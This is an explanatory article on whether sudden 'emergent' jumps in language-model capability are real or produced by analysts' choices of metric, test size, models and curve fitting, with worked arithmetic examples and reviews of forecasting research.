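# How analysts' choices create or erase sudden jumps in measured AI capability

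## What a claim of sudden emergence says and which choices lie behind it

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To claim that an ability is emergent in these models is to claim that weaker models lack it, stronger models have it, and nobody could have foreseen it from the weaker ones. Researchers have made such claims about arithmetic, exam questions and unscrambling words. Whether a claim holds up depends partly on the models and partly on how the analyst tested them and plotted the results.

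### How researchers measure a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short units such as a word, a piece of a word or a digit. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to give the actual next token a higher probability. The training loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gives that token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating point operations).

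Loss falls regularly as models grow. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to existing models, that relates loss to the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the form L(N) = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative constant. Every tenfold increase in N then multiplies the loss by 10^α, which would be about 0.79 if α were −0.1. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but it is an empirical observation and could break down at larger scales.

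Most people are less interested in a model's loss than in whether it can add, translate or write working code. To test this, they use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, such as the share of answers that are exactly right. Plotting the score against model size, compute or some other measure of progress gives a capability curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes scaling laws as much noisier and less reliable for benchmark scores than for loss.

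Three-digit addition is the standard example of sudden emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the accuracy of three sizes of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Test loss fell smoothly over a similar range.

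### The definition and its two parts

Most of the literature uses the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), where Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They expect scores to stay close to random guessing up to some critical scale and to be well above chance afterwards. On an arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10^22 FLOP) and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion (about 10^23 FLOP). A language test called Word in Context required a much larger model. GPT-3 failed it even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with 540 billion parameters and no such change of design.

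CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though both are important to the paper's claims. An ability that improved by only one point from each model to the next would still fit the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore name two separate properties: sharpness, meaning that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictability, meaning that it does so at a scale nobody could have foreseen.

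Other authors define emergence differently. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines emergent capabilities by unpredictability alone, without requiring a steep rise. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), start from the science of complex systems and note that some studies call any ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it. On their own stricter view, as Berti and colleagues explain it, emergence requires a new and simpler mechanism inside the network, so a plot of scores cannot show whether an ability is emergent. The dispute over sudden jumps is mostly about such plots, and the two things to check in them are sharpness and unpredictability.

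An ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings except for the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. All of them abruptly learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, a component that looks back one token formed first, typically 975 steps earlier. The order in which the runs formed this component almost perfectly matched the order in which they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). Howe then fixed the rule that the ability arrives 825 to 1,125 steps after this component crosses a set threshold, and tested it on new runs without changing it. The rule was right in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

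So a steep rise can be predictable, at least for someone who knows the mechanism and can look inside the model. But these were tiny models trained on artificial text. In a language where looking back one token was useful for other reasons, the simple warning sign appeared in all ten runs in which the ability could never form, so Howe had to combine it with a second signal.

Progress can also be gradual but unforeseen. Berti and colleagues describe work by Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition in any of the curves. Yet above roughly 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks, and 84 billion on the harder ones, further gains became unpredictable, and on three benchmarks scores declined. Forecasts over calendar time can also miss without any jump, because steady progress may be faster than people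 expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* records a median forecast that was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, although the same survey was almost exactly right on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

Whether a result could have been predicted also depends on how the analyst extends the curve. In the addition example, accuracy rises by 7 points between 6 and 13 billion parameters, or about 21 points per tenfold increase in size. With model size on a logarithmic axis, a straight line through these two points reaches 32% at 175 billion parameters, so the actual 80% looks like a jump. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches 99%, which makes 80% look somewhat low. Two points are not enough to show which curve is right, and the first, at 1%, could easily be off by a factor of two if the test is short.

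In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei mainly emphasises unpredictability. He writes that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but that other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Critics who argue that the metric creates the jumps have not fully answered this. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that their argument does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

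Whether a jump in capability can be predicted matters for safety. A developer that foresees a steep rise in a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws can prepare safeguards. Without that warning, the model may be in use before anyone has tested for the ability. Bengio and colleagues call this a planning problem and say that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

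### Why no plot can prove a discontinuity

Claiming a sharp rise is weaker than claiming a mathematical discontinuity, and only the weaker claim can be tested. Suppose an analyst has a score for each of several models of different sizes. A continuous function made of straight lines between neighbouring points and a discontinuous staircase with a step between each pair of neighbours can both fit every score exactly. No finite set of models can show which is right, and adding more models only narrows the gaps where a step could be.

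The data can put a lower bound on the curve's maximum steepness. GPT-3's addition score rose by 72 points between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a smooth curve must somewhere in that range climb by at least 64 points per tenfold increase in size. The score could have risen evenly across the range or in a burst at 100 billion parameters.

Wei accepts that a denser set of models might well trace a smooth line, since a model with 1,000,001 parameters will hardly outperform one with 1,000,000. He replies that one still could not predict the rise from the flat stretch before it, which again shifts the argument from sharpness to unpredictability. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses a definition under which the curve for any finite system is smooth and a sharp change exists only in the limit as system size grows without bound. This describes a theoretical model, and a benchmark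 plot can be consistent with it without proving it.

### Three kinds of curve

People claim jumps on three kinds of capability curve, and a jump means something different on each.

Each point on a curve across model sizes is a separate finished model. Ideally the models belong to one family and differ only in scale. Most of the cases Wei and colleagues collected are of this kind, and a jump there means that a larger model can do something the smaller ones could not.

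A curve within one training run follows a single model through its saved copies, called checkpoints, with the training step on the horizontal axis. Howe's results are of this kind, as are those in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which uses the Pythia models, a public family with many checkpoints, at five sizes with ten seeds for each. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random, while the loss fell smoothly. A jump in such a curve shows when the model learned an ability in that run, and a run with another seed may learn it at a different step.

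A curve across release dates plots measured capability against the date each model came out. The models on it differ in nearly everything, including size, data, the further training that follows the first phase, and the tools around the model. The best-known example tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that the time horizon for software tasks, at an 80% success rate, had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. A jump on such a curve usually means that progress sped up, and the ability may already have existed for years.

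How capability changes with model size does not show how it changes over time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined both using the same data, in which experienced workers graded the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of office and professional task. For each group of models, the researchers estimated how much the log-odds of success changed when a task took ten times as long. The change was −0.32 for large models and −0.23 for small ones, so extra size helped mostly on short tasks. It was −0.27 for models from 2023–2024 and −0.28 for models from 2025, so newer models had improved by about the same amount at every task length. The gains over time looked gradual. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, frontier models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to about 70%.

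### The choices, in the order an analyst makes them

Zhao writes the height of a capability curve as A(s) = E[m(M_s, x, y)]. Here M_s is the model at scale or time s, x is a question with right answer y, m is the metric, and E is the average over some distribution of questions. Nobody can draw the curve before fixing the models, the questions and the metric. In practice an analyst makes at least nine decisions:

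1. Which tasks stand for the ability. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated a time saving of at least 10%, which makes it less likely that they would catch an ability at its first appearance.
2. How to prompt the model, that is, how to word the question and whether to add worked examples. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning beat asking for a direct answer only from about 100 billion parameters.
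3. Which metric to use, and above all whether a nearly right answer earns anything.
4. How many test items to include. On a 50-question test scored right or wrong, no score between 0 and 2% is possible.
5. Which models to include. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so nothing in that family shows what happens in between.
6. What to put on the horizontal axis (parameters, compute, loss, training step or date), and whether to make it logarithmic.
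7. What to average over. The exam benchmark MMLU pools 57 subjects into one number, and a curve may also pool several seeds or rest on one.
8. What counts as a jump. Wei and colleagues date GPT-3's three-digit addition and subtraction to the 13-billion model, the first to leave the floor, although most of the rise in addition came after it.
9. Which curve to fit and extend, which in the addition example moved the forecast from 32% to 99%.

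A specification is one complete set of these choices. With only two reasonable options at each of nine steps, there are 2^9 = 512 specifications, and a single published curve shows one of them. Multiverse analysis means running every defensible specification and reporting all the results.

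## How the scoring metric turns steady progress into a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues used a few lines of algebra to show how a family of models can get steadily better at predicting each token while its benchmark score stays near zero and then rises sharply. This happens when the metric gives no credit for answers that are nearly right.

### From falling loss to exact match

The derivation starts from the power law for loss, loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with N parameters and a negative α. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, undoing the logarithm gives the per-token accuracy, the probability of getting one token right given the correct text before it:

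p(N) = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

This rises smoothly towards 1 as models grow. Now suppose the right answer has L tokens and the metric is exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the expected score is

exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L·(N/c)^α)

Token edit distance instead counts how many tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. For answers of the right length, the expected distance is about L·(1 − p), where L is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the probability of getting each token right, so it is proportional to the per-token error rate.

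Take six models, in order of size, with per-token accuracies of 0.40, 0.50, 0.62, 0.74, 0.86 and 0.95.

| Model | Per-token accuracy | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.0% | 0.000001% | 12.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.1% | 0.0001% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 9.2% | 0.007% | 7.6 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 22.2% | 0.24% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 47.0% | 4.9% | 2.8 |
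| 6 | 0.95 | 77.4% | 35.8% | 1.0 |

On 20-token answers, exact match is below 0.3% for the first four models, then rises to 4.9% for the fifth and 35.8% for the sixth. An analyst who saw only that column would report an ability that appears at the fifth or sixth model. The number of wrong tokens, in the last column, comes from the same answers and falls by about two at each step. The columns differ because a small improvement in per-token accuracy (p) affects each metric differently. Raising p by one percentage point always removes a fifth of a wrong token, but it adds about 7.5 points of exact match when p is 0.95 and about 0.00004 points when p is 0.50.

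The six accuracies here rise in nearly even steps by design. A strict power law is more restrictive and limits how large a jump the algebra can explain. Because L·(N/c)^α equals (N/c′)^α with c′ = c·L^(1/|α|), a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper. This changes which part of the curve falls within the range of models tested. The greatest slope is about 0.85·|α| per tenfold increase in size, which is 8.5 points if α is −0.1. At its steepest, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rises by at least 64 points per tenfold increase. That would require an α of about −0.76, so the loss on the answer would have to shrink nearly sixfold for every tenfold increase in size. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration and do not require it to hold, but exact match produces a jump only if the loss on the task itself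 falls at a similarly rapid rate.

### What changes when token errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and defend it as an approximation that produces curves resembling the published ones. The assumption is unnecessary if per-token accuracy means accuracy given that the text so far is correct, because the probability of a fully correct answer is then the product of the accuracies at each position. But the formula p^L still requires accuracy to be the same at every position and on every question, which is also false.

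Suppose model 4's per-token accuracy of 0.74 is an average of 0.98 on the easy half of the questions and 0.50 on the hard half. Exact match on 20-token answers is then 33%, whereas the formula gives 0.24%. In a model family like this, exact match rises from near zero much earlier and climbs more gradually, because the models get the easy questions right first. Accuracy that varies within an answer has the opposite effect. If it is 0.98 at ten positions and 0.50 at the other ten, exact match is only 0.08%. And if the rest of the answer is nearly certain once the first token is right, exact match is about the same as the accuracy on that token, and the answer's length hardly matters. The size of the jump the metric can create therefore depends on the task, and the explanation fits multi-digit arithmetic unusually well.

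### Multiple choice and the Brier score

Multiple-choice grade puts a real step in a smooth curve, whereas exact match only bends it. The grade is 1 if the model gives the right option its highest probability and 0 otherwise. If six models give the right option on a two-option question probabilities of 0.40, 0.44, 0.48, 0.52, 0.56 and 0.60, their grades are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With two options, it can be written as (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. These models score 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.16, and the drop between the third and fourth is about the same size as the others.

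A benchmark's average score jumps only if many questions change from wrong to right at about the same model size. If they change at different sizes, the average rises gradually, even though the grade on each question jumps. The metric alone does not explain why the changes would coincide.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that the Brier score has a weakness too, because it also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose one model gives the right option of four 0.35 and the others 0.22, 0.22 and 0.21. It answers correctly, and its squared gaps add up to a Brier score of 0.56. A second model gives the right option 0.45 and the others 0.46, 0.05 and 0.04. It answers incorrectly, but its Brier score is 0.52, which is lower and therefore better.

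The same paper calculates the score for pure guessing when the squared gaps are averaged over the options: 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. A model that is confidently wrong does worse than guessing, so a model family that improves smoothly from 0.30 to 0.19 on four-option questions, about the level of guessing, may only have become less overconfident.

### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

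Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models that the public could query at the time, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The two tasks were multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers, and each prompt included two worked examples. They then scored the same answers both ways. Performance on answers of four or five digits jumped under exact match but improved smoothly under token edit distance.

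As the algebra also predicts, exact match fell roughly geometrically with the number of digits in the answer, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to it. With more test questions, even the small models scored above zero. Only four models were available, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so the smooth curve could still hide a bend. But the contrast between the two metrics is real, because both were computed from the same answers.

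The second test surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. The researchers used a numerical emergence score to screen combinations of task, metric and model family, and found possible emergence under at most 5 of the 39 metrics. (Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports no emergence under 25 of 29 metrics, a figure from the April 2023 preprint.) Because the score only flags candidates, the researchers also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. The cases on that list involved 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of the cases used either multiple-choice grade or exact match.

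The 92% is the two metrics' share of emergent cases only. To attribute emergence to these metrics, we need to know how much more often it appears in results under them than in results under the others, which depends on how common the two metrics are. If s is their share of all BIG-Bench results, emergence is (0.92/s) ÷ (0.08/(1 − s)) times as frequent under them as under the rest. This ratio is about 27 if s is 30%, about 3 if s is 80%, and 1 if s is 92%, in which case emergence is equally frequent under both groups of metrics.

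Schaeffer and colleagues do not report s. Counting metrics has a similar problem. Their list of 39 includes many specialised metrics, such as several gender-bias scores, and a metric that few tasks use has few chances to show a jump. They note, however, that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, which makes the absence of jumps under the other metrics more informative.

The two metrics do not always produce a jump. Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand and listed 58 as improving smoothly, including a simple-arithmetic task in multiple-choice form. They were surprised to find relatively few emergent tasks in arithmetic and mathematics, where one would expect exact match to produce the most jumps.

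Rescoring the same outputs avoids the base-rate problem, since the task and the models stay fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for Google's LaMDA, the only model family whose BIG-Bench outputs were available. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade. This is better evidence than the 92% figure, but it covers only four tasks, and the doubts about what a smooth Brier curve means still apply.

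The last test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" was an attempt to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. The researchers trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored each network by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs that share rose sharply with network size. They got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when every image in a group was right. These experiments show that a metric alone can produce a jump. They don't show whether it did so in a given language-model case, and the researchers write that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly.

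### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric in 2022. For six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped, they plotted the loss on the correct answer next to the usual score. In all six, the loss improved while the score was still flat, which supports the idea of hidden progress. But on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at about the model size where the score jumped. Exact match cannot have caused these elbows, because the loss is calculated without it. Wei singles out the large elbow on one of the three, a transliteration task that uses the International Phonetic Alphabet.

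They also scored three written-answer tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench provided, including several that give partial credit, and the jump appeared under all of them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a metric can give partial credit and still be far from linear. Two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare the words and phrases in an answer with those in reference answers. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both fell sharply when the per-token error rate rose only slightly, for example from 0.05 to 0.10. BLEU takes a geometric mean over matching runs of one to four words, so an answer with no matching run of four can score zero even if most of its words are right.

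### Whether smooth hidden progress makes the score predictable

The main objection to the 2023 paper is that exact match is the right metric for many tasks. Wei accepts the paper's algebra but writes that people who ask a model for 15 + 23 want 38, and that partial credit for 37 is arbitrary and of little use. On this view, a smooth underlying quantity matters only if it helps to forecast the exact-match score, and in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that it did.

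Once the results are in, someone who looks long enough can usually find a metric that straightens the curve. To make a forecast, the analyst has to choose the metric beforehand and then correctly predict how larger models will score on it.

In the six-model example, a smooth metric lets an analyst foresee the rise in exact-match scores but not its height. Suppose the analyst has tested only the first four models. Their exact-match scores are all below 0.3% and give no sign of a rise. Their per-token accuracies have lately risen by 0.12 per model, so a straight line puts the next two at 0.86 and 0.98. Raising these to the 20th power gives exact-match forecasts of 4.9% and 66.8%. The first is right, but the second is nearly double the true 35.8%, because the per-token forecast was 0.03 too high. Where the curve is steep, small errors in per-token accuracy become large errors in exact match.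 A per-token forecast of 0.95, give or take 0.02, means an exact match anywhere between 23% and 54%.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

With multiple choice the difficulty goes deeper, as the 2023 team and several new co-authors found in a follow-up. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, took five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced how a score arises:

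1. The model assigns a probability to the right option, out of everything it could have written. The logarithm of this probability is the quantity that tracks compute well.
2. The analyst divides it by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the right option's share.
3. The analyst converts the shares into a Brier score, or into a grade of 1 or 0.

For every question, researchers measured how closely the result of each scoring step correlated with training compute across the models of a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step but only about 40% at the second. Turning the shares into a Brier score made little further difference, but turning them into grades lowered the correlations again.

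Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose it gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the answer is right. If it puts the 0.6 on a single wrong option, the answer is wrong. The researchers found that the probability on the wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the right one. They argue that these shifts do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift matters only when a wrong option is close to overtaking the right one.

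Two earlier analyses fit this account. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA showed emergence, Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together, then diverged at the model size where the score rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 6 tasks that improved suddenly with 12 that improved steadily. On the sudden tasks, accuracy rose sharply once the models' perplexity on ordinary text (the exponential of the loss) fell below 8. The gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point in the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters.

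The 2024 result shows that the 2023 remedy is only partial. Switching to the Brier score can make a curve look smooth, but it does not restore the link between scores and compute on individual questions. A forecaster would need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can fit those trends well enough.

### How well forecasts of benchmark scores now work

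Some early evidence that model capabilities are predictable was weaker than it seemed. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on some 56,000 BIG-Bench results and tested it on results held back at random. It explained 94% of the variance on emergent tasks and 95% on the others. But the training data often included the same model's score with a different number of worked examples, or another model family's score on the same task. The network was therefore filling gaps in a table of known results, which is much easier than predicting a larger model's performance from smaller ones. When they held back entire model families and tasks together, the overall figure fell from 95% to 86%.

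In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell. Scores on the rest were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, reversed direction or jumped suddenly. Patterns also varied between studies of the same task. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one research group's models but followed a clean trend in those of another group, which used a different set-up and number of answer choices.

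In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple got much better results by controlling the set-up. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters with one recipe and a fixed ratio of data to parameters. On twelve benchmarks, accuracy Q followed −log Q = A/C^α, where C is training compute and A and α are positive constants fitted to each benchmark. This has the same form as the 2023 exact-match formula, −log(score) = L·(N/c)^α, but uses compute instead of model size. Forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times more compute were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

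Predicting the loss first and then using it to predict the score, as Wei had suggested, missed by more than 4 points, against 1.5 for the direct formula in the same comparison, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score. When averaged over a whole benchmark, the Brier score and the log-probability of the right answer tracked accuracy closely (R² above 0.95), so the disorder that the 2024 study found on single questions does not necessarily make benchmark averages unreliable within one well-controlled model family.

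Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. This matters for emergence claims because the formula forecasts the rest of a rise that has already begun. They also report that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for logistic curves, but it may have a similar limit, because earlier scores at chance level would give it little to use besides the losses.

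*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) presents a forecasting method for models that still score near zero. It keeps the all-or-nothing score but makes the questions gradually easier by showing the model the first part of a worked solution, showing it the whole solution with some words masked, or letting a stronger model influence each token it writes. Accuracy then rises smoothly with the amount of help, even in these models, and more help has much the same effect as more compute. The paper fits one S-shaped curve to both help and compute, then sets the help to zero to forecast unaided accuracy.

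On GSM8K, the model family the researchers studied most closely scores near zero until training compute reaches about 10^22 FLOP. When the models were shown half of the words in each solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scored above 7%. The researchers used these hints to forecast the score of a larger model from models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP. The larger model used a thousand times more compute and scored 25.9%, within 3 points of the forecast. An ordinary curve fitted to the same smaller models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

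This is the kind of evidence that Wei had found missing. Although an exact-match score looked flat, its later rise could be predicted from small models. The larger models already existed when van Adrichem and colleagues made these forecasts, so the forecasts are a test on held-out data and not yet a prediction about an unbuilt model. The method also needs either a worked solution to every problem or help from a stronger model. Its developers expect it to extend to long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, though reference solutions for these may be harder to write and many routes can lead to success.

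## How test size, missing models and the detection rule decide what counts as a jump

The flat start of an emergence curve often consists of zero scores. A zero on a short test is weak evidence that a model cannot do the task, and even weaker evidence that small models are not improving.

### What a score of zero can show

A test's resolution is the smallest difference in score it can register, about 1/n for a test of n items. Schaeffer and colleagues name low resolution as the second cause of apparent jumps, after the choice of metric. If a model's true success rate is 0.2%, it has an 82% chance (0.998^100) of getting every item wrong on a 100-item test. A model with a tenth of that success rate would score zero 98% of the time, so the two models would usually get the same score.

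When a model solves none of the test items, the analyst can still put an upper bound on its success rate. A model with success rate p fails n independent items with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Zero successes in 100 trials therefore puts the rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, and zero in 2,000 puts it below 0.15%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the bound to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934, and drug-safety researchers know it as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the effect. With a language model, thoroughness depends mostly on the prompt and the scoring, and a bound obtained with one prompt does not carry over to a better one.

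The same formula gives the number of items a test needs. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an analyst needs 299 items if the true rate is 1%, 598 if it is 0.5% and 1,497 if it is 0.2%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to tests of harmful behaviour and calculates that the probability of a zero on 520 prompts is 59% if the true rate is 0.1% and 77% if it is 0.05%. The first probability divided by the second is 0.77, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the zero gave no evidence for either rate over the other. In a capability test of 520 items, one small model could likewise be twice as good as another and the results would probably not show it.

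*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) sensibly treats a zero in a table as a "censored zero", meaning that the event did not occur in the sample but may still be possible, and gives it an upper bound. Capability plots could do the same by drawing a bar from zero up to 3/n.

### GPT-3 on a longer test

When Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra test questions, all four of their GPT-3 models scored above chance under exact match on both arithmetic tasks, and accuracy rose with model size. The original GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), contains similar evidence for eight models, because its tests had 2,000 sums per task. The last column below gives the chance that each model would have scored zero on a 100-item test, assuming its measured three-digit accuracy is its true accuracy.

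| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Three-digit sums right, of 2,000 | Chance of zero on 100 three-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 3 | 86% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% | 9 | 64% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% | 6 | 74% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 11 | 58% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 15 | 47% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 18 | 40% |
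| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 168 | 0.02% |
| 175 billion | 100.0% | 80.4% | 1,608 | 0% |

None of the six smallest models scored zero at three-digit addition on a 2,000-item test, but three or four of them probably would have on a 100-item test. Always answering 999 would get about two of the 2,000 sums right, so the smallest model's three correct answers may be luck, though luck is very unlikely to produce nine or more.

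The longer test therefore undermines one part of the emergence claim, that weaker models lack the ability, but the steep rise at the end of the column remains.

Adding questions also quickly becomes impractical. In the earlier six-model example with 20-token answers, the third model had an exact-match rate of 0.007%. An analyst would need about 42,500 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and more than 3 million for the second model.

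### PassUntil: asking until the model succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gets finer resolution by asking a model the same question many times. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers until r of them are right, then scores the question as r/K, where K is the number of samples taken. In practice r is 1 or 2, and sampling stops at a limit such as 100,000 tries. With r = 1, a question that takes 20,000 tries scores 0.005%, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly record a failure.

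Analysts cannot, in general, avoid sampling by calculating the success rate from the model's token probabilities, because a question may have several right answers and the model can often build the same answer from different tokens.

The score is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the success rate, but it is too high on average when r is small. If the true rate is 1%, the average score is 4.7% with r = 1 and 1.9% with r = 2. Weaker models' scores are inflated proportionally more, which makes early growth look slower than it is.

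Hu and colleagues expected success rates to follow exp(−c·N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. This is the previous section's exact-match formula in another notation. If it holds, log(−log(success rate)) plotted against log N is a straight line. They trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used those with up to 1.5 billion to forecast the largest model's success rates. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the forecast was 5.987% and the result was 5.990%. This is the "0.05% deviation" in the paper's abstract, and it was the most accurate of four forecasts. The other three, made with the same method, missed by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the true value. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so the experiment shows that very low success rates grow regularly but is an easy test of forecasting.

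Finer measurement also showed faster growth than the formula allows. On five of eight BIG-Bench tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, the plotted line bent downwards, which means α grew with model size. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On the other three tasks, the shape of the curve was unclear because one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within 100,000 tries. Each task had only 20 questions.

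Hu and colleagues prove that if a task requires many correct steps and every step follows the formula, growth in performance slows as models get larger, because the easy steps drive it at first and the hardest step limits it later. This counts against the common explanation that emergence occurs because hard tasks require many steps to all go right. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A curve with two such mechanisms fits their data well, but they describe their own validation of the idea as superficial.

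GPT-3's three-digit addition scores bend in the same way, but much more sharply. Fitting the formula to the six smallest models in the table gives an α of about 0.08 and forecasts of 1.2% for the 13-billion model and 2.7% for the 175-billion model. They scored 8.4% and 80.4%, and between those two models α is about 0.93. The comparison is rough, because the formula describes randomly sampled answers and the GPT-3 test scored one answer per sum. Still, better resolution does not make this jump predictable. Nearly all the small models had a measurable ability to add, but an analyst who extended their trend would have missed the rise.

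### The floor on multiple-choice tests

PassUntil needs tasks on which guessing almost never succeeds. On a question with four options, random guessing takes four tries on average to succeed, so sampling until a correct answer appears doesn't measure the model's ability.

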